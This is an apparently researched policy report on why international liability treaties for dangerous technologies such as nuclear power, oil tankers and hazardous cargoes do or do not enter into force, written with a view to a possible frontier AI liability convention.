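# Why international liability treaties for new technologies fail to be ratified, and what conditions enable them

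## What a liability convention does and how it comes into force

A liability convention is a treaty that sets out who must compensate the victims of a dangerous activity, on what conditions and up to what amount. Since 1960, states have negotiated more than a dozen, covering nuclear power stations, oil tankers, satellites, hazardous waste, genetically modified organisms and other things that can cause harm across borders. Some have many member states, and victims receive compensation under them. Others have never come into force because too few states ratified them, which means formally agreeing to be bound. No liability convention exists for frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time, and the history of the older treaties is the best available evidence on whether one could come into force.

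### An accident without a treaty

On 30 January 2000 a dam burst at a gold-processing plant in Baia Mare, Romania, and about 100,000 cubic metres of sludge and waste water containing cyanide and heavy metals ran into local rivers. A wave of poisoned water 30 to 40 kilometres long travelled down the Tisza and into the Danube (Hlušičková and Vícha, 2023, *Přeshraniční znečištění v případu úniku kyanidu z těžebního provozu v Baia Mare*). Hungary estimated that the leak killed 1,000 tonnes of fish (Council of Europe, *Tătar v. Romania*).

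The plant belonged to Aurul, a joint venture between the Australian firm Esmeralda and a Romanian company. Romania soon announced that it would not pay any affected state. Esmeralda's chairman suggested that a natural rise in the river's cloudiness and salinity might have killed the fish. Aurul refused to settle, and in April 2001 the Hungarian government sued it in Budapest for 28.59 billion forints, then about $102 million, as reported in RFE/RL's *Hungary files suite for cyanide leakage* (2001).

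A claimant in that position must first find a court with jurisdiction. Within the European Community, the European Court of Justice held that a Dutch grower could sue a French potash mine in either country for discharging salt into the Rhine. Hungary and Romania were outside the European Union in 2001, so they could not rely on that rule. The court must then decide whether to apply the law of the place where the dam burst or the law of the place where the fish died, and the two may differ on which losses can be compensated.

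Under ordinary accident law, a claimant often also has to prove fault, meaning that the defendant was careless. The UN Environment Programme attributed the Baia Mare breach to a mixture of ice, snow, unusually heavy rain and poor design, and a defendant could base its defence on the weather alone. Even a claimant who wins at home must persuade a court in the defendant's country to enforce the judgment against assets there.

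Hungary sued Aurul, but the company went bankrupt. Its successor, Transgold, replaced it in the lawsuit and also went bankrupt. Esmeralda, fearing the Hungarian claims, had itself declared insolvent. The court discontinued the case.

Victims sometimes win compensation without a treaty. In August 2009 the Montara oil well, in Australian waters, blew out and leaked for more than ten weeks. Seaweed farmers on the Indonesian coast, some 250 kilometres away, saw their crops die. Nobody disputed that the operator's incompetence had caused the blow-out, but the operator denied that it owed the farmers a duty of care and that harmful oil had reached them. No one had monitored the Indonesian coast at the time, so farmers from about 30 villages flew to Sydney to testify to what they had seen. A commercial litigation funder paid for the case on behalf of 15,500 farmers. They won in 2021. In November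 2022 the case settled without admission of liability for A$192.5 million, including legal costs and the funder's commission, according to the *Montara oil spill class action* page of the farmers' law firm, Maurice Blackburn. That was roughly A$12,400 a farmer before those deductions, thirteen years after the spill. The outcome also depended on a solvent defendant and a court in the defendant's own country willing to hear foreigners.

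### Why claims against the state seldom help

Hungary had also planned to sue Romania itself. Under the general law of state responsibility, a state that breaches an international obligation must make full reparation. States are also obliged not to let activities on their territory damage other countries. An arbitral tribunal applied this principle as early as the Trail Smelter case of 1938–41, which concerned fumes that drifted from Canada into the United States.

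This is an obligation to take care, so a state can meet it and still have an accident. Hungary would have had to show that Romania supervised the plant badly, and the evidence that Hlušičková and Vícha collect on this is mixed. Local inspectors had twice confirmed leaks from the plant's pipes but found no effect on surface water, and the Romanian side could cite written warnings in which it had asked the company to check its equipment. If a tribunal had accepted those warnings as reasonable care, Hungary would have recovered nothing. A fisherman cannot bring such a claim himself. His government must bring it for him, and an international court can hear it only if both states accept its jurisdiction.

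States could close the gap by accepting state liability, a duty to pay for harm even where they broke no rule, but they have mostly declined. The Convention on Biological Diversity's *Liability and Redress for Damage Resulting from the Transboundary Movements* (2001), a survey prepared for treaty negotiators, found only one treaty that placed original liability on the state, the one covering space objects. A few others require states to top up what a private party pays. States usually choose civil liability, under which the company or public body that runs the activity pays the victims and national courts enforce the duty.

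### The standard parts of a convention

The same provisions appear in liability treaties from the nuclear conventions of the 1960s to the HNS Convention, which covers chemicals and other "hazardous and noxious substances" that ships carry as cargo.

Under **strict liability**, the liable party pays for the harm it caused even if it was not at fault. The two main nuclear treaties, the Paris Convention of 1960 and the Vienna Convention of 1963, allow only narrow exceptions, for war, insurrection and exceptional natural disasters. Claimants must still prove causation. Under strict liability, the Indonesian farmers would not have had to argue about the duty of care, but they would still have had to prove that the oil reached their coast.

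**Channelling** places all liability on one party and frees the others from claims. Under the nuclear treaties, that party is the operator of the installation, even for accidents while the material is being transported. Under the HNS Convention, it is the ship's registered owner. Managers, charterers, salvors and crew are not liable, according to *The 2010 HNS Convention* by the ship insurer West P&I. Victims know whom to sue, and only one party has to buy insurance, but victims lose their claims against everyone else, including firms with more money. At Baia Mare, channelling by itself would have left Hungary with a claim against a bankrupt company and no claim against its owners.

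Conventions usually combine channelling with **compulsory insurance**. The liable party must hold cover or other financial security, so that money exists even if the company fails. Conventions also set a **liability cap**, the most that the liable party must pay for one incident, because insurers can price a fixed exposure far more easily than an open-ended one. Caps have often been low. The original Paris Convention set the operator's maximum at 15 million special drawing rights (SDRs, the International Monetary Fund's unit of account), and the Vienna Convention let a state limit its operators' liability to as little as $5 million. Insurance may also weaken the incentive to take care, since someone else pays for the accident, but there is little research on how much it does so in international settings.

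A **compensation fund** pays what the liable party's cover does not. In the HNS system, shipowners' insurance pays first, then a fund financed by the cargo's receivers, up to a total of about $360 million per incident, according to PortCalls' *UN maritime treaty on hazardous cargo liability takes effect Nov 2027* (2026). The nuclear treaties draw on taxpayers instead. According to the Convention on Biological Diversity's 2001 survey, the Brussels Supplementary Convention required the operator to cover at least the first 5 million SDRs, the state where the plant stood to pay from there up to 175 million, and all member states together to contribute up to a further 125 million. If an accident cost 250 million SDRs, an operator with the minimum cover would have paid 5 million, its state 170 million and the members jointly 75 million. If it cost 400 million, victims would have been left 100 million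 short.

A compensation fund needs a manageable group of payers who share a risk, such as importers of oil or chemicals. The treaties on industrial accidents and genetically modified organisms cover a much more varied set of businesses and have no comparable fund.

The last part of a convention settles **jurisdiction** by naming the country or countries whose courts may hear claims, and requires **mutual recognition**, which obliges the other members to enforce the resulting judgments. This part depends most directly on membership. If the victim's country has joined but the operator's country has not, the convention does not oblige the operator's country to enforce the judgment.

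### From adoption to entry into force

Negotiations end with adoption, when the delegations settle the text. States may then sign it, which expresses support but does not yet bind them to pay or enforce anything. To be bound, a state must ratify and deposit a formal instrument with the depositary, the body that keeps the treaty's records. The dangerous goods convention of 1989 shows the sequence. Under the clauses reproduced in i-law's *Convention on Civil Liability for Damage Caused during Carriage of Dangerous Goods*, states could sign at Geneva from February to December 1990, signatories then had to ratify, and states that had not signed could join later by accession. (Ratification below covers accession too.)

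A treaty binds even its ratifying states only once it passes its entry-into-force threshold, the number and kind of ratifications it needs. Some thresholds simply count states. The HNS threshold, as given in IOPC Funds' *Status of the HNS Convention and 2010 Protocol* (2026), also measures shipping and trade: at least twelve states, four of them with fleets of no less than 2 million units of gross tonnage each, and at least 40 million tonnes of contributing cargo received among them in the previous year. A fund that lives on levies from cargo receivers needs enough of them to pay. It follows that a few large traders can matter more than a crowd of small ones. Belgium, Germany, the Netherlands and Sweden, which ratified together in April 2026, had received almost 28 million tonnes in 2025, against a little over 22 million in 2024 for the eight earlier members combined, according to the IMO's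 *Ratifications to 2010 HNS Convention* (2026). (The IMO, or International Maritime Organization, is the UN's shipping agency.)

Delegations can thus adopt a convention by consensus without any state being bound by it. Consensus means only that no delegation formally objected. A government that dislikes the text can let it pass because it remains free to stay out, and it would lose more goodwill by blocking the text than by ignoring it. Ratification, by contrast, may require parliament to change the law on courts and insurance, and domestic companies to buy cover that foreign competitors do without. There is usually no deadline, and each government has some reason to wait for the others, since a promise of mutual recognition is worth little until the states where the operators are based have made it as well.

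The table lists the main conventions since 1960. It leaves out later amendments, except for the 2010 revision of the HNS Convention, which states adopted while the original was still not in force.

| Convention | Activity | Adopted | In force |
|---|---|---|---|
| Paris Convention | Nuclear installations, western Europe | 1960 | 1968 |
| Nuclear Ships Convention | Nuclear-powered ships | 1962 | not in force |
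| Brussels Supplementary Convention | Public funds for Paris Convention claims | 1963 | 1974 |
| Vienna Convention | Nuclear installations, worldwide | 1963 | 1977 |
| Civil Liability Convention | Oil tankers: shipowners | 1969 | 1975 |
| Fund Convention | Oil tankers: compensation fund | 1971 | 1978 |
| Maritime Carriage of Nuclear Material | Nuclear cargoes at sea | 1971 | 1975 |
| Space Liability Convention | Space objects | 1972 | 1972 |
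| Seabed Mineral Resources Convention | Offshore drilling | 1977 | not in force |
| Dangerous goods convention (CRTD) | Road, rail and inland vessels | 1989 | not in force |
| Lugano Convention | Dangerous activities in general | 1993 | not in force |
| Supplementary Compensation Convention | Nuclear installations: extra funds | 1997 | 2015 |
| Basel Liability Protocol | Hazardous waste | 1999 | not in force |
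| Bunkers Convention | Ships' own fuel oil | 2001 | 2008 |
| Kyiv Protocol | Industrial accidents on shared waters | 2003 | not in force |
| Antarctic liability annex | Environmental emergencies in Antarctica | 2005 | not in force |
| General Risks Convention | Aircraft damage on the ground | 2009 | not in force |
| Unlawful Interference Convention | Aircraft damage from terrorism | 2009 | not in force |
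| Nagoya–Kuala Lumpur Supplementary Protocol | Genetically modified organisms | 2010 | 2018 |
| HNS Convention | Chemical cargoes at sea | 1996, revised 2010 | due 29 November 2027 |

The HNS date comes from the depositary's notice, the IMO's *Fulfilment of requirements for the entry into force* (2026). The 1989 dangerous goods convention needs only five ratifications, but its depositary still lists it as "not yet in force" in the UN Treaty Collection's *Convention on Civil Liability for Damage Caused during Carriage of Dangerous Goods*. The 2005 Antarctic annex, which would make operators pay for the response to environmental emergencies they cause, cannot enter into force until every state with a vote at the meeting that adopted it has approved it. The statuses of the other treaties, including the annex, come from the general published record rather than a fresh notice from each depositary,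 and a late ratification could change any "not in force".

Of the eight conventions that states adopted up to 1972, seven entered into force. Of the twelve adopted since then, three have, and the HNS Convention is set to follow. The later drafters used largely the same elements, so drafting alone is unlikely to explain the difference. A more promising explanation is demand for a treaty, meaning that states and industries are willing to bear its costs because they expect to be worse off without it. After Baia Mare, Hungary had good reason to want a treaty, but the owners of Aurul had much less because they could leave the debts in a bankrupt company. A shared perception of loss exists where both the industry and the states concerned expect to lose something that matters to them if they make no treaty. The question for each case is whether this shared perception existed and whether it led to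 ratification.

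## Nuclear power, where suppliers would not sell without a treaty

The earliest liability conventions grew out of a commercial problem in the United States. In the 1950s Congress opened nuclear power to private companies, and at first none of them built anything. Fear of liability held them back, according to Ben McRae, a lawyer at the US Department of Energy, writing in *International Expert Group on Nuclear Liability (INLEX)*, the International Atomic Energy Agency's 2024 collection of papers by its advisers. A large accident was very unlikely, but it could cost more than operators, suppliers, lenders or insurers were prepared to lose.

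Reactor manufacturers already knew that the government could bear their liability for them. Doeker and Gehring, in *Private or International Liability for Transnational Environmental Damage*, trace this arrangement to the nuclear weapons programme, in which the government had agreed to do so for its contractors. The first power plants were also run by a government operator, which made suppliers the same promise by contract.

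The Price-Anderson Act of 1957 turned this practice into law. It left ordinary accident law in place, so a victim could still sue the maker of a faulty valve. But the operator had to buy insurance that covered everyone who might be liable, so a supplier could lose in court and pay nothing. The federal government backed that insurance, and the Act capped total liability at roughly $500 million.

Western European governments also wanted nuclear power and depended on American companies for the equipment, but those companies had no comparable protection abroad. If a reactor they had sold to a Belgian or Italian utility leaked, a local court could hold them liable without limit under ordinary accident law. They demanded the exemption they had at home, and the European programmes might have stalled without it. General Electric nevertheless supplied the Garigliano plant in Italy, which was producing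 power by 1964, four years before the Paris Convention entered into force. National law and contractual promises presumably reassured some suppliers enough to sell while the treaty was pending.

### The Paris bargain

The talks took place in the Organisation for European Economic Co-operation, the forerunner of today's OECD. Three groups took part in the expert meetings, according to Doeker and Gehring. Governments wanted a promising source of energy, suppliers wanted no liability at all, and European insurers wanted to minimize a risk they could not calculate. Nobody represented the people who might live downwind of a reactor, so the talks lacked the usual conflict in liability negotiations between those who create a risk and those who may suffer from it.

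Most of the Paris Convention of 1960 follows from the suppliers' demand to be free from claims. The drafters placed all liability on the operator of the installation. This liability had to be strict, because if an operator could escape it by proving that it had been careful, victims would have had nobody to claim from under the Convention, and a court might have let them sue the manufacturer under ordinary law. To keep the operator from passing the cost to suppliers, the drafters also gave it almost no right of recourse, which is the right to recover from others what it has paid to victims.

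An operator with unlimited strict liability and no recourse would have struggled to find an insurer. The Convention therefore capped its liability at $15 million, allowed member states to lower the cap to $5 million, and required the operator to hold insurance or other security for that amount. The American scheme provided more than thirty times as much because the federal government contributed. European governments could not agree on a similar use of public money, so they adopted only the private part of the American model and left the public to bear most of the risk.

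Victims gained strict liability, a single defendant and enforceable judgments. They generally had to sue in the country where the accident happened, but after an accident in Belgium, a Dutch farmer would have had the same rights as a Belgian one. In exchange, victims gave up all claims against suppliers, above the cap or brought too late.

### Public money in Brussels and a minimum in Vienna

The cap soon worried suppliers because it was tiny compared with the damage a serious accident could do and the sums utilities were investing in reactors. Suppliers feared they would still bear some liability despite the channelling rule, presumably because a court facing thousands of unpaid victims and one rich manufacturer would look for a way round it. They pressed governments to contribute.

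The result was the Brussels Supplementary Convention of 1963, which added public money above the operator's cover. The international lawyer Gunther Handl attributed this public money to a state's control over a dangerous activity and the benefit it gets from it. Doeker and Gehring reject that explanation and attribute the money to pressure from suppliers. They are inferring motives, and victims would have been better off under the convention whatever the motive was. But their explanation fits the order of events, since governments had refused to pay in 1960 and no accident in Europe had changed their minds.

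States from all over the world negotiated the Vienna Convention of 1963 at the IAEA, and the common interest broke down. Socialist countries did not buy American reactors, so they had no need to satisfy American suppliers. Some developing countries expected to buy reactors and wanted suppliers to be liable. Others expected only to be victims and wanted high compensation. The conference could agree on the Paris principles only with a minimum liability of $5 million, which Doeker and Gehring call derisory. The treaty defines those dollars by the 1963 gold price of $35 an ounce, so a court that applied the clause literally would now arrive at several hundred million. As a compromise, the licensing state also had to ensure that the money was available, which let socialist governments offer a state guarantee instead of insurance.

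The Paris Convention entered into force after eight years. The Vienna Convention took fourteen, although it needed only five ratifications.

### Nuclear cargoes and nuclear ships

Nuclear fuel and waste also travel by sea. The Paris Convention made the operator liable for accidents during transport, but its drafters did not want to interfere with maritime law, so the shipowner remained liable as well, in some cases without limit. The mutual insurers that cover shipowners, known as P&I clubs, excluded nuclear risks from their policies, and shipowners would not carry the cargo on those terms. American, British and French operators therefore promised to reimburse the shipowner for any claim, and in doing so gave up the benefit of their own liability cap. Some governments sent the material on warships.

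Western European states and the United States then worked with the shipping and nuclear industries on a short convention, adopted in 1971, that frees the shipowner and leaves only the nuclear operator liable. Victims received nothing in return for the claims they lost, and only the American delegate suggested raising the limits on nuclear liability in exchange. The convention entered into force in 1975, less than four years after its adoption. Operators, shipowners and their governments all had something to lose without it, and none of them had to give anything up to get it.

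The 1962 convention on nuclear-powered ships began with a similar motive. The United States was building the first nuclear merchant ship, the *Savannah*, and would have had to negotiate with every country whose ports it wanted to visit. It proposed a single worldwide convention instead. This time the possible victims had strong bargaining power, because a port state can turn a ship away. Largely the same governments agreed to a higher limit here than the $5 million they settled for in Vienna a year later. No insurer of the day could have covered the higher amount, so the states that licensed the ships had to make up the difference.

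The text also covered warships. The United States and the Soviet Union declared this unacceptable, and the convention never entered into force, even though it needed only two ratifications, one of them from a state that licensed nuclear ships. Its sponsors could manage without it because they had to cover only two ships, the *Savannah* and the West German *Otto Hahn*, and a handful of bilateral port agreements modeled on its terms was enough.

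### Chernobyl and the attempt at a worldwide treaty

When the Chernobyl reactor exploded in 1986, contamination reached countries far beyond the Soviet Union. The Soviet Union belonged to no liability convention and had no special law on nuclear damage. It was unclear who could be sued, for which losses, in which courts, and whether a Soviet court would enforce a foreign judgment. McRae writes that neither the Soviet Union nor anyone involved in running the plant paid compensation for damage abroad.

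Governments first linked the two existing systems. A victim in a Paris Convention country had no rights under the Vienna Convention, and vice versa. The Joint Protocol of 1988, in force since 1992, extends the benefits of each convention to victims in countries that have joined the other, provided that the operator's country and the victim's country have both ratified the Protocol. The Protocol would not have helped after Chernobyl, because the Soviet Union was in neither system, but Russia, Ukraine and Belarus have since joined the Vienna Convention. The two systems provide different amounts of compensation, which still causes friction. When France approved the Protocol in 2014, it attached a reservation that in effect requires reciprocity from Vienna Convention countries.

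The 1997 Convention on Supplementary Compensation was the more ambitious repair. Any state can join it, whether or not it belongs to the Paris or Vienna Convention. A member with nuclear plants must ensure that at least 300 million SDRs (about $400 million at 2023 rates) are available after an accident on its territory. If that is not enough, all members pay into a common fund, mostly in proportion to their reactor capacity. A reactor with a thermal capacity of 300 megawatts adds 90,000 SDRs, or about $120,000, to its country's share. McRae estimates that the fund would hold about $150 million with the 2023 members and $550 million if every nuclear country joined. The Convention explicitly covers environmental damage and gives a coastal state's courts jurisdiction over accidents in its exclusive economic zone, the waters up to 200 nautical miles from its shore. Coastal states had insisted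 on this jurisdiction because they feared accidents involving passing nuclear cargoes.

The Convention took eighteen years to enter into force, partly because it first needed ratification by at least five states with a combined 400,000 megawatts of thermal reactor capacity. By March 2011 only four had ratified. The United States was one of them and supplied most of the capacity, but reaching the threshold still required another large nuclear country. Japan joined in January 2015, almost four years after the Fukushima accident, and the Convention entered into force that April.

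Another reason is that suppliers needed a treaty less than they had in 1960. Most nuclear countries outside Europe stayed out of the Paris and Vienna Conventions but copied their main principles into national law. In 2007 the American company Westinghouse agreed to supply four reactors to China, which belongs to no liability convention but makes the operator liable under its own rules.

A national law that places all liability on a plant's operator protects suppliers in that country's courts but may not protect them elsewhere. After Fukushima, claimants brought five lawsuits in American federal courts against the plant's operator, TEPCO, and several suppliers. Japanese law placed all liability on TEPCO, but Japan and the United States had no nuclear liability treaty in force between them at the time, so American judges did not have to follow that rule. The defendants won, largely because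 Japanese law set no cap on liability and they could argue that Japanese courts were the more convenient place to sue. The last two cases ended only in May 2021, ten years after the accident. A treaty can spare suppliers this kind of litigation, but that gives them less reason to press for one than being unable to sell reactors at all.

The treaties still don't cover every country with reactors. McRae counts 104 reactors in Paris Convention countries, 81 in Vienna Convention countries and 167 in countries that rely on the 1997 Convention. Another 85 are in countries that belong to no treaty system, including 53 in China and 24 in South Korea. Even willing governments have moved slowly. The members of the Paris and Brussels Conventions agreed on much higher compensation amounts in 2004, but the changes took effect only in 2022, mainly because the European Union's members had to ratify together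 and so had to wait for the slowest parliament.

### India's supplier clause

India departed from the Paris principles that other countries had copied. In 1984 gas from a pesticide plant in Bhopal, run by the Indian subsidiary of the American company Union Carbide, killed thousands of people, and many Indians thought the company paid far too little. India's Civil Liability for Nuclear Damage Act of 2010 placed capped, strict liability on the operator, as the conventions do. But section 17(b) let the operator recover its payments from a supplier whose defective equipment or poor service caused the accident. The BJP, then in opposition, joined the left-wing parties in resisting American demands to weaken the clause, according to the South First opinion piece *Modi's SHANTI Bill promises peace for nuclear suppliers*.

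The 1997 Convention allows recourse only if a written contract provides for it or a person caused the damage on purpose. India ratified it in 2016 but kept section 17(b), so foreign suppliers were not reassured. *SHANTI Act*, a guide by the law firm Norton Rose Fulbright, describes their exposure as open-ended and as a key reason foreign reactor companies hesitated to enter the Indian market.

Under India's nuclear liability Act, an operator could recover from a supplier no more than it had paid in compensation, which the Act capped at 15 billion rupees, about $170 million. This right of recourse alone was therefore a limited risk for a large manufacturer. Section 46 was a less predictable risk because it left room for ordinary accident claims outside the Act. Some suppliers stayed away, but Russia's state-owned nuclear company kept building reactors at Kudankulam in southern India.

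In December 2025 a BJP-led government gave private suppliers most of what they had asked for. Parliament passed the Sustainable Harnessing and Advancement of Nuclear Energy for Transforming India (SHANTI) Act, and the president signed it on 20 December (Sharma 2026, *Shanti Act Advances Reform, Streamlines and Dilutes Liability*). It replaces the 2010 Act and ends the state's monopoly on nuclear power generation. According to a summary of the bill for legislators (Toppo 2025, *Sustainable Harnessing and Advancement of Nuclear Energy for Transforming India Bill, 2025*), the operator no longer has a right of recourse for defective equipment unless a contract provides for it or someone intended the damage.

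A scale based on reactor size replaces the single cap on operator liability. Reactors above 3,600 megawatts of thermal capacity, the largest category, have a cap of 30 billion rupees (about $340 million), twice the old cap. The cap is 7.5 billion rupees, half the old one, for reactors between 750 and 1,500 megawatts, and 1 billion rupees (about $11 million) for the smallest, according to Mondaq's *Sustainable Harnessing and Advancement of Nuclear Energy for Transforming India Bill 2025*. The government pays the difference between the operator's cap and the 300 million SDRs that the 1997 Convention requires, according to the law firm Shardul Amarchand Mangaldas (2025).

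It is not yet clear how much the Act will change. Its provisions take effect only on dates that the government announces in the official gazette, and different parts may start at different times. The government published draft rules on 14 August 2026 for comment by 4 September, according to World Nuclear News' *India begins public consultation on SHANTI Bill rules* (2026). According to *Back in Play*, an analysis from the Washington think tank CSIS, American firms can now compete for Indian contracts, but a nuclear boom is unlikely because renewable energy with storage is cheaper in most cases.

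In February 2026, a group of scientists and former officials challenged the Act in India's Supreme Court, asking it to make operators and suppliers jointly liable, according to Supreme Court Observer's *Challenge to provisions of the SHANTI Act, 2025* (2026). On 17 August the court asked the government whether anything in the Act would stop judges from awarding fair compensation. Chief Justice Surya Kant remarked that the cap on operators would not stop them and that Parliament had passed the law to attract investment, according to The Pioneer's *Nuclear liability cap* (2026). The next hearing is due on 14 October 2026. If the court granted the petitioners' main request, suppliers would face more liability than under the 2010 Act.

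The claim that suppliers would not sell without a treaty is too broad. India belonged to a liability convention for nine years and still could not satisfy the private manufacturers, while China satisfied Westinghouse without joining one. Suppliers wanted legal protection from claims, and their demand was so effective in Europe in 1960 because a treaty was the most practical way to get that protection in many countries at once.

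### Whether the caps are a subsidy

Critics object that the nuclear regime subsidises the industry by capping operators' liability. An operator that is liable for all the damage it causes has to insure against that damage, save for it or charge customers for it. A cap removes damage above a certain sum from the operator's costs. Victims bear the excess, or taxpayers do if the government steps in, and nuclear electricity looks cheaper than it is. Doeker and Gehring similarly see the Paris and Brussels Conventions as limiting liability to suit the development of the technology.

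The two worst accidents show roughly how large the excess can be. By February 2021 the Japanese government had committed more than $76 billion to settling claims from Fukushima. For Chernobyl, the Chernobyl Forum, a group of UN agencies and the three most affected governments, cited official estimates of hundreds of billions of dollars over two decades, and Belarus put its own losses at $235 billion over thirty years. The table uses the Fukushima figure because the Chernobyl figures cover all economic losses, including many for which no court would have awarded compensation.

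| Source of compensation | Available per accident | Share of Fukushima's $76 billion |
|---|---|---|
| Vienna Convention, 1963 minimum at face value | $5 million | 0.007% |
| Paris Convention, 1960 maximum | $15 million | 0.02% |
| Convention on Supplementary Compensation, both layers, 2023 membership | about $550 million | 0.7% |
| Paris and Brussels Conventions since 2022 | about €1.5 billion | about 2% |
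| Price-Anderson Act, recent total | about $13 billion | 17% |

The first two amounts are in 1960s money. Adjusting them for inflation would raise them roughly tenfold but would not change the conclusion. Most of the treaty amounts are minimums, and a state may require more of its operators. After Fukushima, the IAEA's expert group urged governments to set amounts well above those minimums.

Defenders of the regime reply that victims would have had less certain recourse without it. Under ordinary law, they might have had to sue several defendants in several countries, for years, with no assurance that anyone could pay. The foreign victims of Chernobyl had no convention to rely on, and neither the Soviet Union nor the plant's operators paid them anything. This reply comes largely from people who promote the conventions, including McRae and his colleagues on the IAEA's expert group, but what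 happened after Chernobyl supports it.

However, it supports some parts of the bargain better than others. Strict liability, compulsory insurance and a single court all make compensation more certain, but a low cap does not. Insurers need a limit on what they themselves will pay, but the operator can remain liable beyond the insured sum. The United States raises most of its $13 billion by requiring every reactor operator to contribute after a serious accident, so the industry carries much more of the risk than the treaties require. Japan placed all liability on TEPCO and set no cap. TEPCO could not have paid $76 billion by itself, so the state advanced the money. TEPCO and the other Japanese utilities are repaying it over decades, whereas under a low cap they would have owed little of it.

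## Oil tankers and offshore drilling, one treaty joined and one abandoned

Western European governments negotiated the nuclear conventions mainly to satisfy companies that feared lawsuits. The tanker conventions were a response to an accident, and the government that asked for them had just paid for the clean-up.

On 18 March 1967 the tanker *Torrey Canyon*, bound for Wales with 119,328 tons of crude oil, ran onto a reef between Land's End and the Scilly Isles. The oil fouled about 120 miles of the Cornish coast and 50 miles of Normandy, as the Australian judge Rares recounts in *Ships that Changed the Law* (2017). The Royal Navy sprayed the oil with toxic detergents, and British aircraft then bombed the wreck to burn off the oil still on board. The response reportedly cost Britain and France more than $16 million.

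Neither government had an obvious defendant. The ship belonged to a Bermudian company with an American parent, flew the Liberian flag and had an Italian crew. Claimants usually forced a foreign shipowner into an English court by arresting the ship, but this one had sunk. Lawyers suggested arresting a lifeboat that had turned up in Penzance. Britain instead waited for one of the owner's other tankers, the *Lake Palourde*, which put into Singapore in July 1967. A British government lawyer and a court bailiff boarded it and fixed a warrant to the mast. The owner's insurer posted a bond to free it. French officials chased the tanker in a launch as far as the three-mile limit, and caught it in Rotterdam a year later.

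Britain also had to prove fault. In 1956 the House of Lords had rejected the town of Southport's claim over 400 tons of oil dumped to save a stranded tanker, because the town had not proved negligence. The *Torrey Canyon*'s captain had plainly been negligent, but it was unclear whether he worked for the owner or for a company that had chartered the ship. The owner's lawyers argued, in answer to another claimant, that the British bombing had released most of the oil.

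Maritime law also limited what a shipowner had to pay. Doeker and Gehring put the limit in this case at $48, and Infomarine's *Flashback in maritime history* gives $50, the value of a surviving lifeboat. Those figures reflect American law, which based the limit on the ship's value after the accident. English law based it on tonnage and would have allowed about £1.75 million. In November 1969 the owner settled claims of $22 million for £3 million, or $7.2 million, according to a newspaper report that the American senator Muskie placed in the Congressional Record as *Oil Pollution Settlement* (1969). Britain received half, although it had spent more than the whole settlement. The two governments recovered far more than the American rule would have allowed, but only because a sister ship had run short of rope.

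### Dividing the cost between ship and cargo

Britain took the problem to the IMO, which set up a legal committee to draft a convention. Coastal states wanted compensation for their losses, and states with large merchant fleets wanted to protect their shipowners from a heavy new burden. Britain had both interests, since it also represented the marine insurers in London.

The two camps argued mainly over strict liability and the size of the cap. Several national associations of maritime lawyers called strict liability foreign to the law of the sea. They accepted it for nuclear accidents but thought carrying oil was not dangerous enough to justify it. Liberia proposed that governments organise joint relief after a spill instead of burdening the shipping industry. That would have left taxpayers paying for spills, the problem that had brought Britain to the negotiations, and the proposal failed.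 The American delegate suggested using public money only if insurance costs would otherwise drive shipowners out of business. Doeker and Gehring see the same test in the nuclear treaties, where governments contributed because private insurance covered too little. Tanker owners could get enough insurance, so governments paid nothing.

The negotiators settled the conflict by having cargo owners share the cost. Under the Civil Liability Convention of 1969, the shipowner is strictly liable up to a cap that rises with the ship's tonnage, and must carry insurance. Shipowners accepted strict liability on the condition that it was capped and that cargo owners paid the balance, according to i-law's *International Convention on the Establishment of an International Fund*. The Fund Convention of 1971 created a fund to pay that balance, financed by companies that receive oil by sea. Together, the shipowner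 and the fund would at first pay up to 30 million SDRs per spill. The fund also reimbursed shipowners for part of what they paid. States declined even to guarantee the contributions of their own oil companies.

The 1969 convention needed eight ratifications to enter into force, including five from states with at least a million tons of tankers each. Liberia, which had one of the world's largest fleets and had argued for a different system, joined in September 1972, before any western European state. France, Sweden and the United Kingdom ratified on 17 March 1975 and Norway four days later, according to the Dutch Treaty Database's *International Convention on civil liability for oil pollution damage*. Norway was the fifth state with that much tonnage to join, and the convention entered into force ninety days after it ratified.

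Liberia had little to gain by staying out. Members must require proof of insurance from every large tanker that uses their ports, including those registered in non-member countries, so a Liberian tanker trading with France would have needed insurance anyway. This rule removes much of the advantage a shipping state might otherwise get from letting its competitors ratify first.

A coastal state has even less reason to wait. Its fishermen are protected whether or not the shipowner's home country has joined, because compensation depends on where the damage occurs, regardless of the tanker's flag or the owner's nationality. The fund pays if the owner cannot. Importers in a member state contribute only if they receive more than 150,000 tonnes of oil in a year, so a small island state with a long coast and no refinery can get the protection almost free.

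### Why the companies made their own schemes and then accepted treaties

Tanker owners published a compensation agreement, TOVALOP, on 7 January 1969, ten months before governments met in Brussels to adopt the first convention. According to *Pollution at Sea*, TOVALOP took effect that October, and in 1971 the major oil companies added CRISTAL, a contract to top up payments when claims exceeded TOVALOP's limits. Both were private substitutes, agreements among companies to pay compensation that a treaty might otherwise require.

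The companies had reasons to act quickly. The IMO's original mandate after the *Torrey Canyon* included an inquiry into banning large ships with dangerous cargoes from certain straits and coastal waters. The inquiry never took place, but Doeker and Gehring suggest that the prospect of it may explain the major oil companies' cooperation. Closing a few busy straits would have cost them far more than compensating fishermen and hoteliers. National legislation was another threat, because a tanker that called at ports in ten countries could have faced ten sets of liability rules. In October 1969 the US Senate passed a bill based, according to Muskie, on the principle that cleaning up oil spills was a risk of doing business and should not fall on the public.

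TOVALOP and CRISTAL did not make treaties unnecessary. Infomarine describes both schemes as temporary measures until states had widely accepted the conventions, and the companies treated them that way. They revised the schemes in the 1980s to cover the period until two new protocols took effect, and closed them in 1997, after the present treaties had come into force.

A treaty could also bind companies that refused to join a voluntary scheme, which a contract could not do. An owner who stays out of a voluntary scheme saves the premium and leaves the others to deal with the public anger after a spill. The Fund Convention charges every large oil receiver in a member state, so companies that had already agreed to pay under CRISTAL had an interest in a rule that made their competitors pay too. This is an inference from how the schemes worked. The companies may also have expected a treaty anyway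 and preferred to help write it.

The tanker case fits well with the idea of a shared perception of loss. Coastal states expected more clean-up costs that nobody would reimburse, while shipowners and oil companies could expect closed sea lanes and conflicting national laws. The evidence for the states' view is much stronger because they said openly what they wanted.

### Losing the United States

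The compensation limits soon proved too low. In 1978 the *Amoco Cadiz* broke up off Brittany and spilled more than 200,000 tonnes of crude oil. In 1984 an IMO conference adopted protocols that raised the limits of both conventions. The drafters wanted the United States, the largest oil importer, to join. It had signed the 1969 convention on the day it was adopted but never ratified it.

To take effect, the protocol to the Fund Convention needed ratification by eight states whose companies together received at least 600 million tonnes of oil a year. That total was very hard to reach without American importers. The companion protocol on shipowners needed ten states, six of them with at least a million tons of tankers each.

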